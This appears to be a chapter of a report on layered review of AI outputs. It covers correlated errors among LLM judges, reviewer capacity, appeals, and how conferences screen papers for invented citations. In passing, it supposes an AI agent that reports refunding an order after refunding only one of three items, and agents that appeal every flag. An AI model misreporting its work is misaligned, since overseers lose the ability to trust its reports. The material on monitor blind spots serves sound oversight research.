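The assumption that a stricter confidence threshold raises agreement becomes weaker when a judge has to pick the best of many answers, because the judge divides its confidence among them. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments*, measured how often a stricter threshold went with lower agreement, where 0 means never and about 0.5 means the order is random. For one large judge, the figure rose from 0.14 with five candidates to 0.34 with 20. When the method first made a shortlist and then chose from it, the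 figure for that judge was 0.04 or less. Either step can go wrong, so a 10% error limit on each guarantees only 81% agreement overall.

A ladder can be pointless if the cheap judge's confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. In *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the cheap judge was so rarely confident enough that the ladder escalated between 92% and 100% of cases to the strong judge. When the cheap judge did decide some cases itself, the ladder was less accurate than the strong judge alone, and escalating the same number of cases at random worked about as well.

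That comparison is an easy test for any ladder. If the company sent 1,565 random reports to its expert and otherwise followed the check, it would pay about $76,900 in total, more than it pays with no expert. Sending the 1,565 reports that score between 40 and 79 instead costs $39,600, so the scores help it choose which reports to send.

Other ladders do save money. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a ladder matched the best language-model judge on seven sets of material at 6% to 47% of its cost. In another comparison in the same study, the ladder was 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the best single judge when the researchers chose its threshold with hindsight, and 3.0 points less accurate when they chose it on separate data. A published result that uses the best threshold in hindsight therefore overstates the ladder's accuracy.

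Having too few labels can also remove the savings. *JEV-as-a-Judge* describes a cautious rule that sends every case to the stronger judge unless the data show that the ladder is nearly as accurate. With about 100 labels, the statistical uncertainty is so large that an escalation threshold passes only if the ladder loses almost no accuracy.

The thresholds can stop working when the material changes. Jung and colleagues' ladder still reached its targets in more than 90% of runs when they calibrated it on answers from some chatbots and tested it on answers from others. But *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) cites recent evidence that such guarantees fail after a shift unless someone verifies them again. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests monitoring the thresholds over a moving window of recent cases and recalibrating when they drift too far.

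### HALLMARK and invented citations

Conferences now screen papers for citations to work that doesn't exist. Wrongly flagging a citation means accusing a named author of inventing a source, so conferences need a way to tell correct flags from wrong ones. *HALLMARK* tests the tools for this job on 2,526 references. About 1,000 are real, mostly from five machine-learning conferences, and the rest each contain one of 14 kinds of error. Some errors are easy to catch, such as a publication date in the future, while others change only one or two words of a real title. The benchmark tests only whether the bibliographic details are right, so a tool can pass a real paper that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

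The researchers tested 12 language models working from memory, a simple lookup of each paper's permanent identifier, and several models that could search databases. They also tested their own program, bibtex-updater, which compares references with databases using fixed rules. The table shows the results for some of these tools, and what they would mean for 10,000 citations of which 2% are invented, a rate the researchers consider realistic for a conference:

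| Tool | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Invented citations caught (of 200) | Real citations flagged (of 9,800) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5.0% | 95 | 490 | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16.1% | 183 | 1,578 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41.1% | 167 | 4,028 | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 97% | 47.8% | 193 | 4,684 | 4% |
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5.1% | 164 | 500 | 25% |
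| Ladder: bibtex-updater, then Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 3.7% | 198 | 363 | 35% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro has the highest precision of the independent tools, but five in six of its flags are wrong, and it misses more than half of the invented citations. Sonnet 4.6 catches nearly twice as many invented citations, but a reviewer has to read three times as many flags. The better choice depends on how bad each kind of error is and how many flags the reviewers can handle.

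Database searches helped GPT-5.1 find more invented citations, but also increased its false alarms. Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate was 43% with searches, more than triple its rate in an earlier run without them. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned no match, although each database lacks many real papers.

The researchers measured how much this matters by combining the results from three databases in two ways. Flagging a reference when any database lacked it gave a false-alarm rate of 73%, while flagging it only when all three lacked it gave 5%. These rates are close to what you would expect if each database independently lacked 35% of real papers. At least one would then lack a given paper 73% of the time, and all three would lack it 4% of the time. The exact rates depend on the databases, but a single failed search should clearly be a reason to look further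 rather than a verdict of false.

The ladder in the last row follows this advice. The first level, bibtex-updater, can confirm a reference, flag it for a specific error or mark it uncertain. Only uncertain references go to the language model, which can make up to five searches. The model settles about half of these, and the rest count as invented in the table's figures. Counting them this way didn't raise the false-alarm rate on this test set, but the researchers warn that it can create more manual work elsewhere.

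GPT-5.1 did much worse when it received bibtex-updater's output for every reference and made the final decision itself. That arrangement caught 84% of the errors with a false-alarm rate of 14%, compared with 97% and 4% when GPT-5.1 saw only the uncertain references. The scoring of undecided references differs between the two results, which may explain part of the gap. Still, the results are a reason to be careful about letting an upper level reopen cases that a reliable lower level has settled.

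The ladder's 99% detection rate is an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere, because the researchers developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark and some of the benchmark's tests mirror the program's own steps. On a separate part of the data, the ladder's false-alarm rate was about two percentage points higher, at 5.8%. If it still caught 99% of the invented citations, its precision would be 26%. In the table's two bottom rows, the ladder also has a lower false-alarm rate than its first level. That is impossible if first-level flags are final, so bibtex-updater probably behaved differently in the two tests.

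The ranking also depends on what counts as an invented citation. Four of the error types involve a real paper cited with wrong details, such as the wrong conference. If flags on those count as false accusations, bibtex-updater alone ranks above the ladder. A conference should decide which errors it wants to punish before it chooses a tool.

Recent papers need a separate rule for escalation, because many models wrongly flag papers published after their training data ends. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on references from 2024 and 2025. A ladder could send these references straight to a person or a database search, although databases also take time to add new papers.

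Error rates can also change while the name of the model stays the same. The researchers ran two Anthropic models on the benchmark in May 2026 and again in September:

| Model | False-alarm rate in May | False-alarm rate in September |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7% | 16.1% |

Out of 9,800 real citations, Opus 4.7 would have wrongly flagged about 700 in May and 1,500 in September. The cause isn't clear, and the researchers warn that outside hosting services can change without notice. A conference that sized its review team from the May figures would have had far too few reviewers by September. Deployers who rely on a hosted model should test it on the same labelled set regularly, and again before each busy period.

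### Four points for a human decision

Research on ladders of model judges often stops at the point where the last model abstains. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control*, for example, explicitly leaves open how people should review those cases. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, address this for AI-produced research. In their framework, AI agents test each claim with established software, such as Lean for proofs or R for statistics, and a person makes decisions at four points:

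| Point | When | What the person decides |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | Before any check runs | Which claims to test, what counts as acceptable, and which interpretations the software may not choose for itself |
| H2 | After the checks | Whether the software interpreted ambiguous claims as intended |
| H3 | After an audit that compares each check with the claim | Whether to retry after a mismatch, accept it with a label, openly change the claim, or stop with a negative verdict |
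| H4 | At the end | Whether to accept the verdicts, and what to change in the paper |

The second point matters because software can test only a translated version of a claim. Eigner and colleagues tested the claim that the largest value of *x*e^(−*x*), for *x* ≥ 0, is 0.37. The maximum is about 0.3679, so the claim is false if 0.37 is meant exactly and true if it is rounded. When their system tested both readings, two programs refuted the exact reading and proved the rounded one, and a third could settle neither. Only the claim's author can say which reading was intended.

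Nobody can read every check in a large batch, so the framework also includes suggested triggers for human review: a claim that can be read two ways, a check that only partly matches the claim, conflicting results from different tools, an inconclusive or negative result, and a serious mismatch found in the audit. A claim needs less attention if tools that work in different ways have proved it and their tests match its wording exactly.

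Eigner and colleagues warn that these triggers miss a claim that every tool misreads in the same way, because the tools agree and the claim appears to have no problems. The company could have this problem with an agent that reports refunding an order after refunding only one of its three items. If the log comparison and the model judge both check only whether that customer received any refund, both will confirm the report and the expert will never see it. To catch such errors, someone who knows what the customer was owed has to compare a few accepted reports with the original request.

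The framework is still a proposal. The researchers ran only its automatic checks, on two short claims, and have not measured how many errors it finds or how much human time it takes. In their implementation, the same AI system writes the tests for every tool and would conduct the audit, so the tests and the audit are more likely to share a misreading. They suggest repeating the audit on a sample of claims with a different model or a human reviewer.

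### When reviewers are full

Cases start to pile up before reviewers run out of time. Suppose one expert takes 15 minutes on average to review a report, and reports arrive at random. In the simplest queueing model, which also lets review times vary randomly, the average wait before a review starts is

share of the expert's time in use / (reports the expert can review per hour − reports arriving per hour)

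| Share of the expert's time in use | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1 hour |
| 90% | 2.3 hours |
| 95% | 4.8 hours |
| 99% | 25 hours |
| 100% or more | Grows without limit |

If the expert is busy 90% of the time, a 10% rise in escalated reports increases the average wait from about two working hours to 25. A small increase in a check's false-alarm rate could easily add that many reports.

*SARC* (2026), a framework for controlling AI agents, applies a version of this model with several reviewers. It concludes that nobody can sensibly set escalation triggers without knowing how many reviewers there are. It also requires the system to deny an action if no reviewer can get to it while the action is still reversible. That is a sensible rule for deleting data or sending large payments. For the company's ordinary reports, the two-action threshold would be cheaper. It accepts an unreviewed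 report that scores 50 and rejects one that scores 70.

The harm from keeping cases waiting also affects which ones deserve a review. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows in a mathematical model that the threshold for reviewing an AI draft should rise when reviewers are busy, so more drafts go unreviewed. The threshold should be lower when escaped errors do more harm or reviews are more effective.

The company's best ladder needs about 391 hours of expert time for its 1,565 escalated reports. If only 231 hours are available, the company should keep reviewing the 925 reports scoring between 60 and 79 and accept the 640 scoring between 40 and 59. Because it pays fewer fees, its total cost rises by only 11%, from $39,600 to $44,000, but missed falsehoods triple, from 18 to 56. A manager who watches only the total cost could overlook this increase, especially if customers bear some of the harm. The company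 should record every change to its thresholds and recalculate both error rates.

Reviewers can also respond to a growing queue by spending less time on each case, a change that doesn't show up in any threshold. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long cases have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each one, how often they overrule the system, and how many planted errors they catch. If the load exceeds the maximum, the system has to slow down, pause its less important agents or add reviewers.

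*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes a similar limit for institutions that receive large amounts of AI-written material, capping the total hours of review in each period. To prevent a backlog, it gives each submitter an allowance and attaches a cost to every submission beyond that allowance. The company could do the same with its agents, so that one faulty agent couldn't fill the queue.

Any special route for excess submissions needs enough capacity of its own. If extra submissions first require an identity check, for example, and staff can do only 50 checks a week, a second queue will form in front of the first.

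## When a higher level of review is no more reliable

The top level of the company's ladder makes the final decision, which is reasonable because the expert there is right 95% of the time. Other deployers choose their top level by seniority, price or model size and assume it will be more accurate. If it isn't, the extra level can do more harm than good.

### A reviewer who makes things worse

Suppose the expert leaves, and a senior reviewer who is right 80% of the time examines all 1,400 flagged reports. The reviewer's verdict replaces the check's. Of the 950 true reports, the reviewer clears 760 and rejects 190. Of the 450 false ones, the reviewer rejects 360 and clears 90.

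| | Missed falsehoods | False accusations | All errors | Cost of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every flag | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | $58,000 |
| Reviewer decides | 140 | 190 | 330 | $63,600 |

The reviewer reduces the number of errors by two-thirds but raises their total cost by $5,600, not counting the cost of the review itself. Correcting 760 false accusations saves $30,400, but the 90 new missed falsehoods cost $36,000.

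The loss comes from letting the later verdict overrule the earlier one. A flag is still evidence after a reviewer disagrees with it, so the company should combine the two verdicts by multiplying their likelihood ratios. The odds that a flagged report is false are 9 to 19. This reviewer is four times as likely to call a true report true as to call a false one true, so a verdict of true reduces the odds to 9 to 76, a probability of 10.6%. If the reviewer agrees with the flag, the probability rises to 65%. Both probabilities are above the 9.1% threshold, so the company should reject a flagged report whichever verdict the reviewer gives.

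Someone who weighs both verdicts will therefore keep the first one in this case, so the cost stays at $58,000. The review has no value unless the reviewer is right more than 82.6% of the time.

The same reviewer can help where the first check's evidence is weaker. If the reviewer clears a report that scores between 60 and 79, the chance that it is false falls from 14% to 3.8%, so the company should accept it. Sending only those 925 reports to the reviewer would reduce the cost of errors to $42,400, a saving of about $17 per review, which is slightly more than the reviewer's $15 fee.

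### Why a senior reviewer may be no better

A higher level of review often has the same evidence as the level below it. If a payment log is missing a day's entries, a larger model that reads the same log won't have them either. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), models revised their answers on the advice of a judge. On a set of instruction-following tasks, a judge that couldn't see the instructions made the results 8 and 12 percentage points worse in two repeat runs. When the same judge could see them, the results improved by 6.5 and 5 points. Another judge produced no such improvement even with the instructions, so having the evidence is necessary but not always enough.

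Reviewers may also defer to an earlier verdict. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) tested whether models noticed when an answer relied on a clause that had since been replaced. Qwen2.5 14B caught 41% of these faults on its own but only 7% when a status line wrongly said that the clause was in force. A Gemma model caught about the same share either way (32% and 31%). The comparison covers only nine clauses, so it shows that deference can be strong but gives little evidence of how common it is.

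*Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) models deference as a fixed chance that a reviewer copies the previous decision. Suppose the company's 95% expert copies the flag half the time. Without copying, the expert's reviews of the 1,400 flagged reports reduce the cost of errors from $58,000 to $30,900, but with copying they reduce it only to $44,450. Each review then saves less than $10 on average, so the company loses money by paying $15 for it.

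Fatigue can have a similar effect. If a reviewer is right 95% of the time in the morning but 80% by late afternoon, the company should let a late-afternoon verdict of "true" overrule a flag only if the report had less than about a 29% chance of being false before the review. Flagged reports average a 32% chance, slightly above that limit.

Reviewers at a higher level can also be less accurate because they see a larger share of hard cases. Suppose a reviewer is right about 95% of easy reports and 70% of hard ones. If a fifth of all reports are hard, the reviewer will be right about 90% of a random sample. If three-fifths of escalated reports are hard, the same reviewer will be right about only 80% of them.

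### The effective number of judges

Model judges can also make the same mistakes because they learned from similar data. A panel of such judges provides less evidence than its size suggests. The *effective number of judges* measures this:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here *n* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors. The effective number is *n* when the errors are independent (*r* = 0) and falls to 1 when the judges always err on the same cases (*r* = 1). As *n* grows, the effective number approaches 1/*r*, so a panel with a correlation of 0.5 counts as no more than two independent judges, however large it is.

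Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured these correlations on 400 pairs of answers, where each judge had to pick the better answer:

| Panel | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
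| Six frontier models, including those three | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| The six frontier models and the five open ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

GPT, Claude and Grok come from different companies, yet all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. Their majority vote was still the most accurate in the table. A deployer shouldn't replace accurate judges with poor ones just to make the panel more independent, because the effective number measures how much statistical information the votes contain and doesn't predict how accurate their majority will be. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the three models averaged 71% accuracy, but their majority vote was right 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the mixed panel's.

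The experiment doesn't show why frontier judges share so many errors. Shared training data is a plausible explanation, but similar training methods or ambiguous questions could also contribute.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a larger, earlier study, found the same pattern across more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. That baseline is probably too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated the weaker ones, because it marked their wrong answers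 as correct when it would have made the same mistake.

### Escalating to a judge with the same blind spots

A ladder keeps its cheap judge's confident verdicts, including the wrong ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* tested whether more expensive judges would catch such mistakes made by Jev, a fast classifier that scores work against written criteria. The researchers had three higher-tier models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek judge the items behind Jev's 84 most confident errors. These models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 94.8% of their verdicts, compared with the 52% expected if the errors were independent.

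As a result, escalating Jev's uncertain cases to those models never beat the best single judge by more than 1.7 percentage points, even with thresholds chosen in hindsight. Some of the "errors" may be debatable, since human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 items that had several raters. Escalating cases this way can still save a lot of money, but a deployer shouldn't expect it to correct the cheap judge's worst mistakes.

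Asking one model several times adds even less. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, had the small model Qwen3-1.7B choose between two answers. It was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Because the model was right less than half the time, a majority of independent votes would have been even less accurate, so the error correlation between repeated votes is better evidence. On the same test, it ranged from 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and from 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax ones. Predictions that accounted for this correlation were within two points of every jury's actual accuracy, while predictions that assumed independence were typically off by eight or nine. Upgrading the judge did not reliably help either. None of nine comparisons between successive MiniMax releases showed a statistically significant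 gain, and on one of the data sets the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 was slightly less accurate than the 1.7-billion one.

Choosing a model from another family doesn't guarantee different mistakes. In Pavlíček and colleagues' comparison of fact-checking judges, where a larger model did worse than a smaller one, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model's errors overlapped more with those of Google's Gemma than with those of the smaller Qwen. The researchers also had an auditing model assess quotations, and when this second procedure reached a verdict, that verdict replaced the judge's. Accuracy rose by ten points in the arrangement whose errors overlapped least with the judge's, and by three in the one whose errors overlapped most. There were only six arrangements, and each also overturned 4 or 5 percent of the judge's correct verdicts.

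A deployer can sometimes find a better panel by measuring how much the judges overlap. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges supplied only about two effective votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. When they replaced one or two judges in a panel of the five or seven most accurate with judges ranked 15th or lower, the panel's accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 points, because the removed judges had mostly duplicated the others. Even a heavily correlated panel can be useful. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 judge configurations supplied only about 2.6 effective votes, but together they outperformed each configuration alone.

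### People at the top

A human reviewer can get evidence that a model lacks, for example by phoning the customer. But people who only read what the AI system shows them may miss its errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked the work of AI agents. They missed small errors with serious consequences when they used the usual display of the agent's steps. A new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final verdicts were not meaningfully more accurate.

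Experts can also defer to an AI system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI system's wrong answer. It also describes an experiment in which people anchored on a risk score they were shown, and their decisions became no more accurate.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), reviewers checked whether requests for default judgment, which a court can grant when a defendant doesn't respond, met a list of requirements. With an AI assistant that cited evidence, they were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and over 25% faster than without it. They also correctly rejected far more of the requests in one category of major error. This supports giving reviewers such an assistant, but the comparison was with people working alone, so we can't tell how much the people added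 to what the assistant could have done by itself.

### Approval from every level or from any level

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz studied how an organisation should combine fallible decisions. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) explains that they compared a *hierarchy*, which accepts a proposal only if every level approves it, with a *polyarchy*, which accepts it if any one level does. A hierarchy accepts fewer bad proposals than a polyarchy but rejects more good ones. *Revisiting the Unitary Actor Assumption* (2026) notes that their 1988 paper also covers rules that require any number of approvals between one and all.

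Suppose the company runs two checks on all 10,000 reports, each with its usual 90% detection rate and 10% false-alarm rate. The last column shows what happens if each check repeats half of the other's errors. Their errors then have a correlation of 0.44, the same as among Hossain and colleagues' six frontier judges.

| Accept a report if | Missed falsehoods | False accusations | Cost if errors are independent | Cost if half are shared |
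|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check passes it (no second check) | 50 | 950 | $58,000 | $58,000 |
| Both checks pass it | 5 | 1,805 | $74,200 | $67,000 |
| Either check passes it | 95 | 95 | $41,800 | $49,000 |

Given its costs, the company should accept a report if either check passes it. If a missed falsehood cost more than $760, the company should require both checks to pass. Adding another approval therefore makes sense for deleting customer data but not for routine reports.

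Shared errors weaken each rule's main advantage. Requiring both approvals would let through 25 false reports, rather than the five expected if errors were independent, and accepting either approval would wrongly reject 475 true reports instead of 95. A second flag would also be much weaker evidence, raising the chance that a report is false to only 47% instead of 81%.

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, applied the theory to 28 language models and 174,384 votes. Their model assumes that the judges' underlying scores have a common component, which no number of votes can average out. The scores of open models from different families had a correlation of about 0.6. At that correlation, if each judge is right 80% of the time, a majority vote of unlimited size would be wrong about 14% of the time.

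In the same study, choosing the number of required approvals based on the severity of the two errors reduced the average loss by 13% compared with majority voting. Also accounting for shared errors raised the reduction to 16%. A deployer with time for only one of these improvements should therefore start by choosing the number based on severity.

### Appeals as error correction

A company can also review a verdict only when someone objects to it, as appeals courts do. In *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995), Steven Shavell argues that the losing party often knows whether the decision was wrong. If appealing is costly and the higher court is more likely to reverse wrong decisions than right ones, most appeals will come from people whose cases were wrongly decided. The higher court can then concentrate on cases that are more likely to contain mistakes, which may be cheaper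 than making every trial more careful.

This can make even the company's 80% reviewer useful. Suppose the teams that run the agents can appeal a flag if they attach a record of the work. They appeal 90% of the wrong flags and 20% of the correct ones, which makes 945 appeals. The reviewer clears 684 true reports and 18 false ones, and the cost of errors falls to about $37,800. With a $15 fee for each appeal, the total is about $52,000, still less than the $58,000 cost of rejecting every flagged report. If the teams appealed every flag, an appeal would no longer be evidence that the flag was wrong, and the cost would return to $63,600 plus fees.

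An AI agent that has nothing to lose by appealing might contest every flag, so the company needs to require evidence that is hard to produce for a false report. Appeals against flags also can't correct falsehoods that were never flagged, so customers need a separate way to object when the company accepts a false report. In a case that *Flow-by-Flow* describes, citations to nonexistent court decisions got past both the lawyer who filed them and the trial court, whose order relied on them. A higher court vacated the order on appeal.

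### When an extra level helps

An extra level is worth adding if

savings from errors it corrects > cost of errors it introduces + price of review and delay

For the senior reviewer, the left side is $30,400 and the right side is $36,000 before any fee. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) gives a related rule for deciding who should go last when the right action is known but people or agents may carry it out wrongly. The rule is to divide each one's chance of correcting an error by their chance of introducing one, and to put those with higher ratios later. Someone who corrects 80% of errors and spoils 20% of correct work has a ratio of four, so they should go before someone who corrects only 50% but spoils 5%, whose ratio is ten. The company also has to weigh the two kinds of error by their costs and by how many cases of each kind reach the reviewer.

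The left side of the inequality is likely to be large when the new level has evidence the lower one lacked, or makes its mistakes on different cases. The new level also has to stay accurate on the cases that reach it, and its verdict has to be strong enough to change what the company does.

### Testing a level of review

*Blind re-review* measures how much a reviewer defers to the first verdict. The company hides that verdict in some cases and compares the results with those from similar cases where the reviewer could see it. An expert who is right 95% of the time would clear 66% of the flagged reports when judging them all independently, but only 33% when copying the flag on half of them and judging the rest independently. The company can measure that difference without knowing which reports are true.

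In a study of matching patients to clinical trials, *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) had reviewers give their own verdicts first. Where they disagreed with the reference verdict, the researchers showed them the reasoning behind it and asked them to revise their answer, keep it or call the case ambiguous. This order is sensible because the first verdict measures the reviewer's own judgement, and the later discussion can still correct it. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) similarly calls a doctor's agreement an "endorsement" if the machine's verdict was on the screen and a "measurement" if it wasn't.

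Hiding the earlier conversation from a model judge may not be enough to make its review more reliable. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) found no significant difference between a model that reviewed work in a fresh session and one that reviewed it in the original conversation. It also describes earlier research in which a second round of review by the same model increased false positives by 62%.

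*Seeded cases* are reports with known answers that the company mixes into the queue to measure accuracy directly. They include true reports, so that the company can measure both kinds of error. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested an AI reviewer on summaries of company accounts that had either no defect or one planted wrong figure, such as a number from the wrong period or with transposed digits. It also counted how many lines of the original accounts the reviewer looked up, which can help separate a reviewer who didn't look at the evidence from one who looked and misjudged it. Spreading seeded cases across the day would also reveal fatigue. The sample has to be fairly large, because a reviewer who gets 80 out of 100 cases right could have a true accuracy from 71% to 87%, and the company needs to know whether it is above 82.6%.

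Reversal rates are easy to collect but can be misleading. The 80% reviewer reverses 61% of the flags and the 95% expert reverses 66%, so they look almost equally good. Even the share of reversals that are correct isn't enough to judge a reviewer. The 80% reviewer is right in 89% of reversals but still loses the company money, because the other 11% are so costly. The company should establish the truth for a random sample of both reversed and upheld verdicts, then calculate the cost of each kind of error.

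If these tests show that two levels share their mistakes, the company should give the upper level different evidence before it tries a different reviewer. For example, after a model judge has read the agent's report, the next level could look up the bank record instead of having a larger model read the same report. Similarly, when several judges without reference material agree that a claim is true, *JuryProbe* (2026) sends the claim to be checked against evidence if there is a high risk that the judges share an error. The company can test whether the change worked by measuring how many of the lower level's known errors the upper level repeats.

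The company also needs a rule for when to stop. If a second independent reviewer who is right 80% of the time also clears a flagged report, the chance that it is false falls to 2.9%, and the company should accept it. Having a second reviewer check everything the first one cleared would save about $17,100 in errors but take 2,250 reviews in total, so each review would have to cost less than $7.60. If a review costs $15, the company should stop at the original flag. Once it has stopped, it should reopen a case only for new evidence, such as a bank record or a customer's complaint, and not because someone more senior wants another review.

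## What follows a verdict of false, and how it changes later declarations

After the company stops reviewing a flagged report, it still has to decide how to respond. So far it has only redone the task. It could also ask the agent for proof, tell the customer that the earlier message was wrong, take the agent out of service, or charge the supplier that built it. Some of these responses would do much more harm than others if the report turned out to be true, so they need more evidence.

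### A threshold for each response

The two-action rule works for any response. The company should take a step if the chance that the report is false is above

harm if the report is true / (harm if the report is true + benefit if it is false)

The figures for redoing the task are the same as before, and the rest are new and made up. Each row assumes that its response is added to the ones above it.

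| Response | Harm if the report is true | Benefit if it is false | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the agent for evidence | $2 | $98 | 2% |
| Stop relying on the report and redo the task | $40 | $400 | 9.1% |
| Correct the record and tell the customer | $100 | $150 | 40% |
| Suspend the agent | $900 | $600 | 60% |
| Charge the supplier a penalty | $1,900 | $100 | 95% |

A report with one flag has a 32% chance of being false, so the company should ask for evidence and redo the task, but not yet tell the customer anything. Two independent flags raise the chance to 81%, which justifies suspending the agent. Only a third flag, which raises the chance to 97%, would justify a penalty. If the company charged the supplier for every report with one flag, 950 of the 1,400 charges would be unjust.

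A penalty also depends on who caused the falsehood. Suppose the payment system showed the agent that a refund had gone through when it hadn't. The company should correct the agent's report, but the supplier did nothing wrong. If the supplier is at fault for 80% of false reports, there is only a 78% chance that it deserves the penalty for a report with three flags. The company would have to find out why the report was false before charging anyone.

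A company can suspend an agent because of a pattern in its reports instead of a single report. If the check flags 30 of one agent's 100 reports, correcting for the check's errors gives an estimate that about 25% of them are false, with a range of roughly 15% to 37%. That could justify suspending the agent even though the company doesn't know which reports are false, but it wouldn't justify telling any particular customer that a report was wrong.

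### Invented citations at ICLR and ACL

Conferences that screened papers for invented citations in 2026 faced the same choice with more at stake, because authors could lose their publication if a paper was flagged.

In its policy on language models, the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, warned authors in advance that they would be responsible for any substantial falsehood a model put in their papers, and that those papers could be rejected without review. In November, ICLR (2025) added that it would use detectors of AI-written text only to decide which papers to examine. It would act only if one of the senior reviewers overseeing a paper found concrete evidence, such as an invented reference.

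In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) reports that software extracted the references from each paper and searched for them in several databases and on the web. The organisers say the software had a "significant false positive rate". For example, it flagged real papers whose foreign titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs therefore reviewed the flags, and the program chairs then checked all of them again by hand. At least three people reviewed each affected paper before the conference rejected it, and authors could appeal afterwards.

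ICLR rejected 779 of 19,525 submissions for all kinds of violations combined, but it doesn't say how many involved references, how many flags were false alarms, or how many appeals succeeded. Outsiders therefore can't calculate the precision of the software or of the human reviewers. A conference could publish these counts without naming anyone.

ICLR treated suspected AI-written reviews more leniently than citations of nonexistent papers. If two detectors both classified a review as entirely AI-generated, the organisers notified the area chair, who considered this when judging the review's quality. Only reviewers who repeatedly wrote poor reviews would lose their place in the reviewing pool. This was sensible because a person can confirm that a cited paper doesn't exist but can rarely confirm who wrote a paragraph.

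The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) acted much later in the process, after it had accepted papers for its 2026 conference. It checked the final versions and found more than 100 papers with citations to work that didn't exist. Software flagged the citations and senior organisers confirmed them. ACL then rejected the papers, although it acknowledged that some authors might already have booked their travel. Its statement doesn't mention an appeal or a chance to reply before the rejection. In an update, ACL said that the affected papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

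A wrongful rejection does more harm at that stage, so rejecting a paper should require stronger evidence. Even if ACL's reviewers were right to reject 98 of 100 papers, they would have rejected two by mistake. Giving authors a short time to reply would probably have prevented most such mistakes with little effort, because an author who cites a real paper can usually send a copy. The conference should also tell authors which reference it doubts, since they can't answer a general accusation of "hallucinated references".

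The blog post *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) asks what one invented reference reveals about the rest of a paper. It discusses an independent analysis that found at least 53 papers with invented references among those accepted by NeurIPS in 2025, and asks whether the organisers should retract them or let the authors correct them. Removing a reference requires only good evidence that the cited work doesn't exist. Retracting the whole paper requires a further reason, such as evidence that its results are also unreliable or a rule that the authors knew about. ACL relies on a rule that holds authors responsible for every citation, whether a person or a model invented it.

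### Heavier penalties and weaker rights of reply

Later policies went further. According to *258篇论文因参考文献问题被拒* (2026), an article by Paperpal, which sells a reference checker, the language-processing conference EMNLP rejected 258 papers by 1,166 authors in August. Rejection required at least one reference with a title that doesn't exist, or at least three in which half or more of the authors were wrong. These criteria are specific enough for authors to check their own papers. The organisers also planned to recommend further limits for 35 authors who had several papers rejected.

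EACL, the European conference in the same field, sets a lower threshold for a heavier penalty in 2027. If senior organisers confirm even one "unverifiable" reference, they may reject the paper and ban all its authors from submitting to the 2027 and 2028 conferences. But a reference can be unverifiable because the databases lack it, and the penalty falls on every author even though only one may have compiled the references. The organisers should probably use their discretion to ban an author only when they can show that the cited work doesn't exist and that the author was responsible for the reference.

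The clearest example of separate thresholds comes from a different problem, detecting AI-written papers. NeurIPS required papers in its 2026 position-paper track to be substantially human-written and used a detector to find violations. A paper's score is the share of its passages that the detector classified as AI-generated.

| Score | Other evidence required | Papers | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
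| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejection, normally without appeal |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers in the track or another rejected paper | 79 | Rejection, normally without appeal |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Rejection, normally without appeal |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Rejection unless the authors prove they complied |

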